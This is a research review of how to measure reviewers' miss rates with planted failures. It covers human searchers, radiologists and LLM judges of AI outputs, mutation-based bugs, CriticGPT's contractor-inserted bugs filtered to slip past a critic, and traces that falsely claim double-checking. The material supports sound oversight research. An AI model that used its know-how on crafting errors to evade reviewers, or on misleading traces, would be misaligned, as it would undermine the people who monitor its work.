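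Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many of the misses were slips of the finger by people who had got used to answering "no". They asked 20 people to look for a tool among as many as 18 objects, with a tool present in 50%, 10% or 2% of displays. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Those without the key missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools at these three rates, while those with it missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Of the corrections, 94.4% turned a miss into a hit.

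Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity does not affect the miss rate when people can correct themselves. But only ten people had the correction key. Their miss rate rose from 4% to 10%, and although the rise was not statistically significant, a test on so few people could easily miss a real effect. Kunar and colleagues cite three later studies in which a correction key reduced misses but did not remove the low-prevalence effect. The effect also survived when experimenters told people to slow down or made them wait before answering. Finger slips therefore explain only part of the effect, and that explanation probably applies best to reviewers who approve a rapid stream of short items with one key. Fleck and Mitroff point out that radiologists, by contrast, typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image.

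The ten people without the key caught 90% of the tools at a base rate of 50%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.70%. At a base rate of 2%, they caught 69%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.06%. Both pairs of rates give a d′ of about 3.74, while the criterion c rises from 0.59 to 1.37. The ideal shift at that d′ is ln 49/3.74, or 1.04, so their criterion moved about three quarters as far as it ideally would. This figure is rough because it pools ten people's answers and the lower false-alarm rate comes from only about six false alarms.

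### The same mammograms in a clinic and in a test

The study closest to a planted test of reviewers at work comes from breast screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones, each with a fictitious name and history, to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, and one of them read each case, depending on who was working. The extra cases raised the base rate of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported noticing that a case did not belong. Nine months after this part of the study ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours. They knew they were in a study, and half of the cases contained cancer.

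The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%) in the clinic, while the average miss rate on the same cancers in the session was 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the session, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. Excluding cases that a radiologist had already read in the clinic did not change the pattern, so memory is unlikely to explain it.

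The clinic miss rate comes from 50 readings, 15 of them misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 44%. The session produced about 300 readings of cancers, but they came from only six people looking at the same 50 cases, so they carry less information than 300 independent readings would. Evans and colleagues report a significant difference (p < 0.005), but their chi-squared test assumes independent readings. The direction of the result is credible, but the true gap could be a good deal smaller or larger than 18 points.

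The false alarms fit a change in criterion less well. The radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the normal cases in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that was not statistically significant. The session rates give a d′ of 1.79 and a c of −0.28, and the clinic rates give a d′ of 1.37 and a c of 0.16. If d′ had stayed at 1.79 while the catch rate fell from 88% to 70%, the false-alarm rate should have dropped to about 10%. Perhaps the radiologists searched less thoroughly in the clinic, which would fit the idea of a quitting threshold. But with 50 normal cases, the difference between 10% and 20% is five cases, which could be chance.

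On these figures, c moved by 0.44. The ideal shift between base rates of 50% and 1% would be 2.6 if d′ were 1.79, or 3.4 if it were 1.37, so the radiologists made only about a seventh of the ideal shift, far less than the three quarters in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment. The two tasks differ in too many ways for the reason to be obvious, but the contrast means that a tester cannot assume a standard adjustment for rarity.

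The clinic and the session differed in more than the base rate. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real. A more serious alternative is that false alarms had consequences only in the clinic, where flagging a healthy woman's mammogram would normally bring her back for more tests. This alone could have made the radiologists readier to flag in the session. It weakens the study as evidence about rarity, but the study still matters to a manager who wants to know whether a separate test predicts daily performance, because all of these differences would affect that prediction together, and the miss rate in the clinic was two and a half times the rate in the session.

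In an earlier experiment with radiologists, Gur and colleagues (2003) varied how often chest images contained abnormalities such as nodules and rib fractures, and found no significant effect on the area under the ROC curve. That area measures how well readers tell abnormal images from normal ones across all possible cutoffs, so it would stay the same if readers only changed their cutoff, even if they then missed many more abnormalities. According to Evans and colleagues, Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that the readers' confidence ratings had changed with the base rate, in a way consistent with a shift in criterion. The 2003 experiment therefore found stable discriminability, as most laboratory work does, but it is not evidence that the miss rate is stable.

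### When rarity makes people flag more

In some experiments rarity has the opposite effect. Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people items that varied gradually from one category to another, such as dots ranging from purple to blue. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Participants also broadened what they counted as a threatening face or an unethical research proposal when those became rare.

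Feedback seems to explain much of the difference. In later experiments of this kind, which Caruso and colleagues review, people who learned after each answer whether they were right became less willing to report rare targets, while those who got no feedback became more willing. When targets are rare, people who get feedback repeatedly find out that "no target" was correct, and they learn to expect that answer. Someone who keeps answering "no" without feedback may start to wonder whether they are overlooking something.

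In visual search, withholding feedback tends to weaken the low-prevalence effect without reversing it. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked experts and novices to tell cancerous blood cells from normal ones. Caruso and colleagues report that both groups became more cautious about flagging rare cancerous cells when they had feedback, but showed no significant shift without it. Across the whole meta-analysis, feedback after each answer was associated with a larger shift in criterion, so laboratory studies that give it may exaggerate how much rarity affects people at work. However, Fleck and Mitroff found a strong effect without feedback, perhaps because they told participants before each set of displays how common the targets would be.

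Reviewers of AI outputs usually hear about many of their false alarms but few of their misses. This probably makes them more reluctant to flag, although the experiments above did not test this pattern of feedback. Telling reviewers about every plant they miss can have the opposite effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) found that exaggerated reports of people's misses in a mammogram task made them too ready to flag, according to Caruso and colleagues' summary. Anyone running a planted test should therefore decide before it starts what feedback to give, and keep to it, because a change in feedback could by itself alter the catch rate.

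### Shifts in the criterion of automated reviewers

An automated reviewer's criterion can also shift for reasons unrelated to how common failures are. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured this in five large language models (LLMs) that checked an AI assistant's restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all the customer's requirements or broke exactly one. When it broke one, the customer reviews supplied as evidence included one that exposed the error. The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence the same and varied the trace, an account of the steps the assistant had supposedly taken. The LLMs saw either no trace, a short summary, a detailed walkthrough, or a walkthrough with an added claim that the assistant had double-checked the requirement in question. That claim was false when the recommendation broke the requirement.

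On average, the reviewing models caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of trace detail, but they rejected more correct recommendations as the traces became more detailed. When the evidence did not name the restaurant that each customer review described, the average false-alarm rate rose from 39% with no trace to 60% with the two most detailed kinds, and the average criterion c fell from −0.94 to about −1.6. The effect varied widely between models. From no trace to the most elaborate one, the false-alarm rate of Qwen3-next-80b rose from 58% to 96%, while those of two Claude Opus models rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Naming the restaurant in each piece of evidence reduced false alarms considerably, but they still rose with the length of the trace in the three models other than Claude.

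Chen and colleagues describe this as a pure change in criterion, with d′ staying between about 2.3 and 2.7. The rise in false alarms is clear, but the claim about d′ is less certain, because when a reviewer catches practically every error, the value of d′ depends heavily on how the analyst corrects for rates of 100%. The experiment also used only 19 tasks with obvious evidence, and half of the recommendations contained errors, so it doesn't show how the same models would respond to rarer errors.

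It does give a reason to present plants exactly as genuine outputs arrive. Suppose genuine outputs come with detailed traces and a tester plants failures without any. In Chen's tasks, the catch rate would have been close to 100% either way, so the mismatch would not have shown. It could matter with harder failures. If d′ were 1.5 and the false-alarm rates were the averages above, the reviewer would catch 89% of the planted failures and 96% of the genuine ones. The tester would then estimate a miss rate of 11% when the real one was 4%.

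An LLM that judges each item in a fresh session cannot learn from earlier items that failures are rare. A test with many failures therefore need not distort its criterion, provided that the instructions and the presentation of each item are the same as in daily use. Instructions that mention an error rate, however, can change how a reviewer behaves. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages*, described earlier, looked up more figures when the experimenter told it that errors were common. Reviewers that keep a record of past items, or see many items at once, could also adapt to the proportion of failures.

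### A separate exam or plants in daily work

The two main ways to test a human reviewer are to set a separate exam, in which perhaps half of the items contain failures, and to mix planted failures into the daily queue. An exam quickly gives a precise figure, but the reviewer applies a criterion suited to the exam. A reviewer who cannot recognise the plants in the daily queue judges them by the same criterion as the genuine failures. But the plants also make failures more common, which may change the reviewer's criterion for everything in the queue.

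If one item in 1,000 in a queue contains a genuine failure and the organisation adds enough plants to make up 2.9% of the items, about 3% of the items the reviewer sees will contain a failure, thirty times the natural rate. The next table shows the effect on the reviewer with a d′ of 2.49, who catches 89% of failures in an exam where half of the items contain one. In the rows, the reviewer makes a seventh of the ideal shift (as the radiologists did), three quarters of it (as Fleck and Mitroff's participants did), or all of it.

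| Share of the ideal shift | Exam (50% failures) | Daily work with plants (3%) | Daily work without plants (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seventh | 89% | 85% | 80% |
| Three quarters | 89% | 58% | 20% |
| All | 89% | 44% | 6% |

These figures are illustrations, since nobody has shown that a person makes the same share of the ideal shift at every base rate, and few experiments have used base rates below 1%. They show why it matters how strongly reviewers adapt. The three figures are similar for a reviewer who adapts little, and even the exam overstates the catch rate by only nine points. The exam is badly misleading for a reviewer who adapts as much as Fleck and Mitroff's participants. The planted rate of 58% is accurate while planting continues, but if the organisation ran the test for a month and then stopped, the catch rate could eventually fall to 20%.

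An organisation could try to correct an exam result by measuring the reviewer's false-alarm rate in daily work and calculating the catch rate from H = Φ(d′ + z(F)). In the mammography study, the session gave a d′ of 1.79 and the false-alarm rate in the clinic was 20%, which together predict a miss rate of 17%. The radiologists actually missed 30%. Allowing for unequal spread, with a slope of 0.5, lowers the prediction to about 14%, which is even further from the actual rate. The small samples could account for part of this error, but the method also cannot allow for a reviewer who searches less thoroughly in daily work.

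Plants in the daily queue seem to change how people search. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed extra targets into simple letter searches and measured how many of the ordinary targets people found. In the experiment most like a planted test, 81 people looked for either a T or an O among similar letters. Each letter appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays, and the researchers then added 50 displays that each contained a target, 40 with one letter and 10 with the other. The catch rate on ordinary targets rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter planted often and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, though the second change was not significant. Some participants received feedback on the plants, but even those who did not became better at finding the frequently planted letter.

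In a separate experiment, the researchers found no benefit for a letter they had never planted. The added displays had reduced that letter's share of all displays from 10% to 7.5%. Eye-tracking in a further experiment suggested that the plants affected where people looked. In displays without a target, people looked first at letters that resembled the one planted most often, so they were less likely to overlook that letter when it appeared. False alarms were too rare for the researchers to calculate d′ or c, but the pattern looks more like a better-directed search than a lower criterion.

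The base rate of each kind of failure therefore matters as well as the overall rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, although the rarest items may also have been harder to see. If an organisation plants many invented citations but no arithmetic errors, its reviewers will probably get better at noticing invented citations, including those that weren't planted. The measured catch rate will then be right for citations while the programme lasts, but it could be much too high for arithmetic errors, even if both kinds of error were equally easy to spot before the planting began.

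Plants may also affect work outside the queue that contains them. In an experiment described in a conference abstract, *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult*, Son, Park and Hyun (2016) had people alternate between two searches and changed the base rate in only one. Performance in the other search also changed when the items in both looked alike, but not when they looked different. A reviewer of two similar streams of AI-written code might carry a criterion from the stream with plants to the one without.

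The effect of planted failures can last for a while after the planting stops. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short block of frequent targets, with feedback, made people readier to report targets in later blocks where targets were rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists this as the only one of seven remedies in an earlier study that helped people find rare targets, and notes that it also raised false alarms. An organisation that audits its reviewers immediately after it stops planting could therefore still measure too high a catch rate. The experiments lasted hours at most, so they cannot show how long the effect would last in a job.

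Planting fewer failures keeps the queue closer to normal but makes the test slow. Evans and colleagues needed nine months to test 50 cancers while roughly tripling the base rate. If genuine failures occur once in 1,000 items and the organisation doubles that rate, it must put about 100,000 items through review to test 100 planted failures. That may be practical for an automated reviewer that handles many items, but rarely for a person. An organisation that permanently plants failures at a steady rate can use more of them, because its reviewers then always work at the higher failure rate and the measured catch rate applies to their normal conditions.

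## Side-by-side tests of planted and genuine errors

If an LLM judges each item in a fresh session under the same instructions and catches planted errors more often than genuine ones, the difference probably comes from the errors themselves, not their rarity. Researchers who have compared the two found some planted errors easier to catch than genuine ones and others harder. Much of this disagreement comes from how the researchers made the planted errors.

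### The same circuits with two kinds of bug

The most closely matched comparison comes from hardware design, where engineers describe a circuit in code, such as Verilog, and simulate it before manufacturing it. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 LLMs to find bugs in such code by reading alone. Each of 42 designs had a correct version and two faulty ones. One faulty version contained a genuine bug, made by an LLM trying to meet the specification. The other was a copy of the correct version with one mechanical change, or mutation, such as a swapped operator or a flipped comparison. Mahmud kept only designs where simulation confirmed that the correct version passed the tests and the faulty ones failed. A reviewing model saw the specification and one version at a time, and answered whether the code was correct or buggy.

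| | Genuine bugs | Mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of faulty code | 504 | 504 |
| Misses | 28 (5.6%) | 9 (1.8%) |
| False rejections of the correct version | 22% | 21% |

Each genuine bug has a corresponding mutation in the same design, so differences between circuits cannot explain the gap. A change in the models' readiness to flag cannot explain it either, because they rejected the correct version about equally often in both halves of the experiment. The pooled rates give a d′ of about 2.4 for genuine bugs and 2.9 for mutations, although these rates combine models with very different criteria. An estimate based on the mutations would have put the miss rate at a third of its real value.

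The factor of three is uncertain because the 504 judgements come from 12 models reviewing the same 42 bugs, so they are not independent. A confusing bug tends to mislead several models at once, and a weak model tends to fail on many bugs. Llama 3.3 70B alone missed nine genuine bugs and four mutations. The other 11 models missed genuine bugs in 19 of 462 judgements (4.1%) and mutations in 5 of 462 (1.1%), so the gap does not depend on the weakest reviewer. But the 28 misses of genuine bugs could all lie in as few as nine designs. Mahmud's significance test (p < 0.001) and intervals (3.7% to 7.9% for genuine bugs, 0.8% to 3.4% for mutations) treat the judgements as independent and therefore understate the uncertainty. Ten of the 12 models missed more genuine bugs than mutations, but for eight of those ten the difference was only one or two bugs. It is credible that the models miss genuine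 bugs more often than mutations, but the ratio could change a good deal with another 42 designs.

Mahmud suggests that mutations are easier to detect because they change one visible symbol, whereas an LLM's bug sits in code that was all written to look right. The experiment did not match the surrounding code, so it cannot separate the effect of the bug from the effect of the code around it. Mutations may also be easier to detect because the models remember the original code. The correct versions come from a public benchmark that could be in the models' training data, and a model that has seen the original might notice that an operator has changed. It could not rely on such memory when checking a company's private code.

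The miss rate also varied by kind of mutation. In the full set of 50 mutated designs, the 12 models missed ten mutations, six of which swapped the two outcomes of a conditional expression. The miss rate was 5% for swapped outcomes and zero for swapped logical operators. A tester who planted only swapped outcomes would, by luck, have come close to the genuine miss rate.

All the reviewers were models, and people might overlook a single changed character more easily than a badly designed block of code, which would shrink or reverse the gap. The genuine bugs also came from one family of code-writing models, Qwen2.5-Coder, and a more capable model's bugs may be harder to find.

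A verdict of "buggy" counted as a catch regardless of the reason the model gave. An audit of the explanations in Mahmud's main set of 114 designs found that 94% of the correct verdicts named the real defect. Counting only those as catches raises the pooled miss rate from 4.3% to 9.8%. The audit did not cover the mutations, so the gap on this stricter measure is unknown.

### Mutations as a stand-in for real software faults

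Software engineers have long checked their automated tests by counting how many deliberately altered programs, called mutants, the tests expose. Several studies have examined whether this count indicates how well the tests detect real faults. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) reports that Andrews and colleagues found hand-planted faults harder to detect than real ones, and concluded that carefully selected mutants give a good indication of how well tests detect real faults. In 2014, Just and colleagues found that detection of mutants correlates with detection of real faults.

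Two detection rates can be perfectly correlated and still differ widely. Suppose three sets of tests expose 60%, 70% and 80% of mutants and 30%, 40% and 50% of real faults. The correlation is perfect, but the mutant score overstates the real one by 30 percentage points every time. Such a score can show which of two reviewers is better, or whether training has helped. Turning it into a miss rate requires measuring the gap on real faults.

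Researchers also ask whether mutants are "coupled" to real faults, meaning that a test that exposes the mutant will also expose the fault. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, analysed almost 15 million mutants and a set of past high-priority faults, and found evidence of coupling. Mutation testing of the code changes that introduced the faults would have produced mutants that existing tests missed, and new tests for those mutants could have prevented the faults. This is a good reason to use mutants to find gaps in a set of tests, but it does not establish that tests catch mutants and faults equally often.

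Results about tests also don't transfer directly to reviewers, because tests run the code and reviewers read it. A swapped operator that matters only for one rare input may escape most tests but be obvious to a reader. The choice of mutations also adds bias. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard mutations may include too many simple arithmetic and logical bugs and too few faults in algorithms or data structures.

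### Bugs that contractors inserted to get past a critic

OpenAI's CriticGPT study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), reached the opposite result with bugs that people had inserted. Its catch rates are out of date because it used models of the GPT-4 family, but its method is still instructive. The researchers paid contractors to add subtle bugs to ChatGPT's answers to programming questions and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractors also ran an LLM critic on the altered code and had to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

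The study compared its inserted bugs with bugs in ChatGPT's answers that a person had already noticed during ordinary quality rating. The inserted bugs were rated more severe, and people's reviews of them more often left out a clear and severe problem. Because the comparison set excludes genuine bugs that people overlook, the study shows that its inserted bugs were harder than detected bugs, but not that they were harder than genuine bugs in general.

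Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' lower catch rate mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in specialist knowledge, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

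The choice of bugs also affected how much better the models seemed than humans. Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on the inserted bugs, but preferred CriticGPT's critiques only 63% of the time on the already detected bugs. One likely reason is that most of CriticGPT's training data came from inserted bugs. Without an added search step, it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. An automated reviewer trained on planted failures is therefore likely to do better on new plants of the same kind than on genuine failures.

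The researchers also trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code, to check that the alterations left no trivial clues. Small models did poorly and larger ones did better. This check is useful but indirect, because a classifier could succeed just by noticing the bug. Training a classifier to separate planted failures from genuine ones would be a more direct check. If it succeeded, the tester would know that the two groups differ detectably and could look for the clue.

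McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that the inserted bugs were quite different from natural LLM errors, and suggested training models to insert more natural ones. *BugPilot* (2025) instead had coding agents add features to existing software and collected the bugs they introduced by accident. These had a more natural mix of types than deliberately inserted bugs, and coding models trained on them improved slightly more with half as many examples. So far they have not been used to test reviewers. *Tricky²* (2026) had two OpenAI models insert one new bug each into programs that already contained a human bug. The stated reason for not using natural LLM bugs is that records seldom show which code a model wrote, and much code is private. Mahmud avoided this difficulty by using failed attempts at benchmark problems, where automated tests had already separated right answers from wrong ones.

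### How filtering lowers the catch rate

Checking plants against a reviewer makes a test harder even if nobody improves a single plant. Suppose that a reviewer catches a given error with probability h each time it looks, and that the tester keeps only errors that the reviewer misses once. An error then survives with probability 1 − h, and the reviewer's average catch rate on the survivors is

E[h(1 − h)] / E[1 − h],

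where E stands for the average over all the errors made. If half of the errors have an h of 0.9 and the other half an h of 0.1, the catch rate falls from 50% before filtering to 18% after it. The contractors' rule of at least one miss in three attempts is milder, and would lower it to 27%. If every error had an h of 0.5, neither filter would change anything. The filter works by changing the mix of difficulties, so its effect depends on how widely they vary.

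In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) filtered errors this way on a large scale. GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read 623 machine learning papers, listed the main claims and rewrote passages so that a claim no longer held. A fresh copy of the same model discarded errors it judged too easy, then searched each altered paper and discarded any error it found. Only 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT 5's survived. Further losses left 713 altered papers with one error each, and the researchers asked five models to list up to ten suspect passages per paper. GPT 5 found the most errors, 39%. When only its top-ranked passage counted, it found 9%.

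GPT 5 found 44% of the errors that Gemini had inserted and 31% of those it had inserted itself. The other four models also did worse on GPT 5's errors than on Gemini's. Xi and colleagues cannot say whether GPT 5 writes subtler errors or discarded more of the easy ones. If GPT 5 could have found all the discarded errors under the same conditions, its catch rate on its own errors would have been about 95% with the discarded errors included, instead of 31%. Neither figure is an estimate of how many genuine errors it finds.

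Filtering can also make a comparison between reviewers unfair. If a company keeps only the planted errors that model A missed and then tests models A and B on them, A starts at a disadvantage. When Xi and colleagues ranked the five models, they therefore left out results in which the same model had both inserted the error and searched for it.

### Genuine errors in published papers

*To Err Is Human* provides a set of genuine errors to compare with these. Its checker, built on GPT-5, looked for objective mistakes such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. Human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 potential mistakes it flagged in published papers, a precision of 83%. The share of mistakes it missed could not be calculated because nobody had a complete list of the mistakes in those papers. To estimate it, the researchers injected 90 mistakes into their own papers, and the checker found 60% of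 them.

The catch rate on genuine mistakes thus remains unknown, and any estimate of the total number of mistakes depends on it. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper in 2,500 published papers. If 83% of those are genuine and the checker catches 60% of genuine mistakes, the average paper contains about 6.5. If it catches only 30%, the average is about 13.

Correcting for the type of mistake hardly changes the estimated catch rate. The checker found 67% of the injected mistakes in mathematics, 62% of those in tables and figures, 56% of those in text and 54% of those in cross-references. These rates can be reweighted to match the mix of types it reported in published papers, allowing for the mistakes of each type that it missed. Doing so raises the overall catch rate from 60% to about 62%. The adjustment assumes that genuine and injected mistakes of the same type are equally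 hard to find, which is uncertain.

The 60% is well above GPT 5's 39% in FLAWS, although both tests planted errors in machine learning papers. The filter probably accounts for part of the difference, but the injected mistakes also included plain slips such as miscalculations and wrong citations, and the checker could report any number of problems. The instructions also affect the detection rate. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems wrote ordinary peer reviews of 115 papers, each with one inserted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews, and it sometimes recorded the error in its working notes but left it out of the final review. A planted test should therefore give reviewers their ordinary task rather than tell them to look for a known error.

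Other researchers have collected genuine errors. Xi and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark by Son and others (not the team behind the experiment on alternating searches), which contains 91 errors that people annotated in 83 papers. The papers came from withdrawn preprints and PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published work. Such collections are also imperfect because withdrawal notices often do not say exactly what was wrong, a withdrawn paper may contain further errors, and comments on PubPeer can be mistaken.

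None of these sets has both a planted and a genuine error in the same paper, whereas Mahmud's has both in the same circuit design. A researcher could build such a set by taking a paper with a known genuine error, correcting that error and planting another in the corrected copy. The reviewer would then see three versions of the same paper, so topic, length and writing style could no longer explain a difference in catch rates.

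### The bias that each method makes likely

The comparisons give some idea of what to expect from each way of making errors, but most are based on only one or two experiments.

| Method | Likely error in the measured catch rate |
|---|---|
| Mechanical mutation | Too high, at least for automated reviewers |
| Insertion by a model | Often too high, because the errors are tidy and fall into few types |
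| Insertion by a person | Too high or too low, depending on the person's skill and instructions |
| Insertion from the reviewer's own checklist | Too high |
| Any of these, followed by a filter against a reviewer | Lower than without the filter, and often too low |

In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), LLMs wrote faulty programs meant to resemble students' work, but their errors were tidier than the students' own. Annotators took 164 of the 196 LLM-written programs for human work. However, 68% of those programs had errors in a condition or at a boundary, such as a loop that runs once too often. The students' errors were much more varied, and 28% of them fitted none of the named categories. The annotators rated the LLM's errors as more plausible than the real ones because each looked like a single clear misunderstanding. Reviewers may therefore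 be unable to tell which errors were planted, and the test may still contain the wrong mix of errors.

People can also choose unrepresentative errors to plant. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes a test in which an LLM had to find foreign material in documents. It found 9 of 12 absurd insertions, many of which used the phrase "dolphin choir", but only 6 of 12 statements whose meaning the experimenter had reversed. The difference is in the expected direction, though with so few items it could be chance. An organisation that tested only with absurdities would learn little about how often plausible mistakes are missed.

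A test is circular if its planted errors come from the list that the checks were designed to cover. Venkat and Anjali planted eight kinds of error, all from such a list. Four checks that applied fixed rules caught every planted error of their kind, and for the kinds that relied on an LLM's judgement, the system withheld between 70% and 90% of the altered answers. It withheld 43.7% of the wrong answers that the database system had really produced, but this overstates how well it detected them, because it also withheld between a third and two fifths of the unaltered correct answers. On these figures, the system barely distinguished genuine wrong answers from correct ones, despite its strong results on planted errors.

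Genuine failures also vary in difficulty, so a comparison depends on which ones the researcher collects. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested automated reviewers on 110 faulty Python functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Each function had passed the tests shown to the model but failed hidden ones. His main reviewer caught 10.7% of them in a single reading. Counting a catch in any of eight readings raised this to 30%, but the reviewer then also flagged 16% of the correct functions. Mahmud's reviewers caught about 96% of their faulty modules. The two studies used different tasks and reviewers, but one obvious difference is that Dong's faulty functions had already passed some tests. An organisation that runs automated tests on its outputs before review should expect its genuine failures to resemble Dong's more than Mahmud's.

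### Wrong labels

Mahmud began with 120 pairs of correct and faulty modules, and the 12 models missed a bug 118 times in total. He then examined faulty modules that had narrowly failed their tests. Six had the same logic as the correct version and failed because of quirks of the simulator, such as its handling of deliberate delays. Those six pairs, 5% of the set, accounted for 59 of the 118 misses, and removing them lowered the pooled miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%. Three of them had also made most models appear to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one fine-tuned code generator. With those three removed, nine of the 12 models missed none of that generator's bugs.

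So few labels could do so much damage because the reviewers were good. If a share m of the supposed failures is in fact sound, and the reviewer has a true miss rate M and flags sound items at rate F, the measured miss rate is

(1 − m)M + m(1 − F).

With m and F both at 5%, a reviewer who really misses 2% of failures appears to miss 6.7%, more than three times as many, while one who really misses 40% appears to miss 42.8%, only slightly more. If the wrong labels are mostly among the genuine failures, as Mahmud's were, they also make planted failures look easier to catch, relative to genuine ones, than they are.

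Sometimes nobody can tell whether a label is right. In Dong's study, three groups of automated reviewers never flagged 57 of the 110 faulty functions. Two LLM raters judged that for 44 of those 57, the written specification did not settle what the hidden tests required. That judgment needs independent confirmation, because Dong added the analysis after seeing the results and one of the raters was the AI agent that had run the study. Ambiguity also does not fully explain the misses. With more reviewers and readings, 43 of the 68 functions that both raters called undetermined were flagged at least once.

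Items labeled sound can also have defects, which inflates the measured false-alarm rate. All 12 of Mahmud's models rejected one module labeled correct, and he found that it contradicted a diagram in its specification. In two of his studies, Dong read every flag on supposedly clean items, and some pointed to real defects he had introduced while preparing the material.

Discarding the planted errors that a reviewer finds makes wrong labels more common among the rest, because no reviewer can find an error that does not exist. If 1% of the plants are harmless, and the filter keeps 7% of the real errors and 95% of the harmless plants, about 12% of the surviving plants will be harmless. The effect seems to have been smaller in FLAWS, where human annotators checked 58 of the surviving errors and rejected one. With a sample that small, however, the true share could be as high as about 9%.

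If testers recheck only the failures that every reviewer missed, where wrong labels are most likely, they will remove false misses but leave false catches in place, and the catch rate will be too high. Mahmud chose which modules to recheck by how narrowly they had failed their tests, regardless of whether the models had missed them. Testers without such a measure can recheck a random sample of the catches along with the misses.

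## Why failures already known are a biased comparison set

An organisation that doubts its catch rate on planted failures can check whether the rate is similar for genuine failures already on record, by showing them to another reviewer or rerunning an automated reviewer on them. But a failure is recorded only if somebody catches it or later traces visible harm back to it. The record therefore omits failures that slip past the reviewer and cause no noticeable harm, which a miss rate should also count.

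Suppose 200 real failures pass through the queue, the reviewer catches 100, and 20 of the others are found later. The record then holds 120 failures. Dividing 100 by 120 gives a catch rate of 83%, when the true rate is 50%. Testing a different reviewer on the recorded failures avoids this mistake, but those failures are still likely to be easier to catch than average.

### Testing one reviewer on another's catches

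The earlier example with easy, moderate and hard failures shows how large the effect can be. Reviewer A catches half of all genuine failures but a much larger share of the easy ones.

| Difficulty | Catch rate | Share of all genuine failures | Share of those A catches | Share of those A misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 20% | 38% | 2% |
| Moderate | 0.70 | 30% | 42% | 18% |
| Hard | 0.20 | 50% | 20% | 80% |

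Now give A's catches to reviewer B, who is exactly as good as A in every class. B catches 0.38 × 0.95 + 0.42 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 69.5% of them, although B would catch only 50% of all genuine failures. In the earlier notation this is

Σ p(x)h(x)² / Σ p(x)h(x).

The numerator contains h(x) twice, once for A's chance of catching the failure and recording it, and once for B's chance of catching it afterwards. The rate estimated from the record exceeds the true detection rate by the variance of h(x) across genuine failures, divided by the true rate. Here that is 0.0975/0.50, or 19.5 percentage points. If every failure were equally hard to catch, the variance would be zero and the estimate would equal the true rate.

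The planted catch rate in this example was 77.5%. An organisation that compared it with 69.5% would conclude that its test overstated the real catch rate by 8 points, when the actual error is 27.5 points. The already detected bugs in the CriticGPT study were selected in the same way.

The bias reverses if the record holds only failures that got past review, as a file of customer complaints might. B catches 30.5% of the failures that A missed, because four fifths of them are hard. If a record mixes failures that A caught with failures that A missed, B's catch rate can fall anywhere between its rates for the two groups. With all of A's catches and a random fifth of A's misses, it would be 63%.

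These figures assume that A and B err independently within each class, so B is no more likely to catch a hard failure when A has caught it. In practice, failures within a class usually vary in difficulty. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) cites research from the 1980s on programs written separately to do the same job. The programs tended to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone. If A and B also tend to miss the same failures, B catches more than 69.5% of the failures A catches, and if B always gave the same answers as A, it would catch all of them.

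AI reviewers seem to share many blind spots. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a finding that nine LLM judges from seven model families counted for only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 between any two judges. Differences in difficulty in the example produce a correlation of 0.39 between A and B, so the example is not extreme. Reviewers with different strengths could have the opposite effect. If A mostly finds arithmetic errors and B mostly finds invented citations, B may do worse on A's catches than on genuine failures in general.

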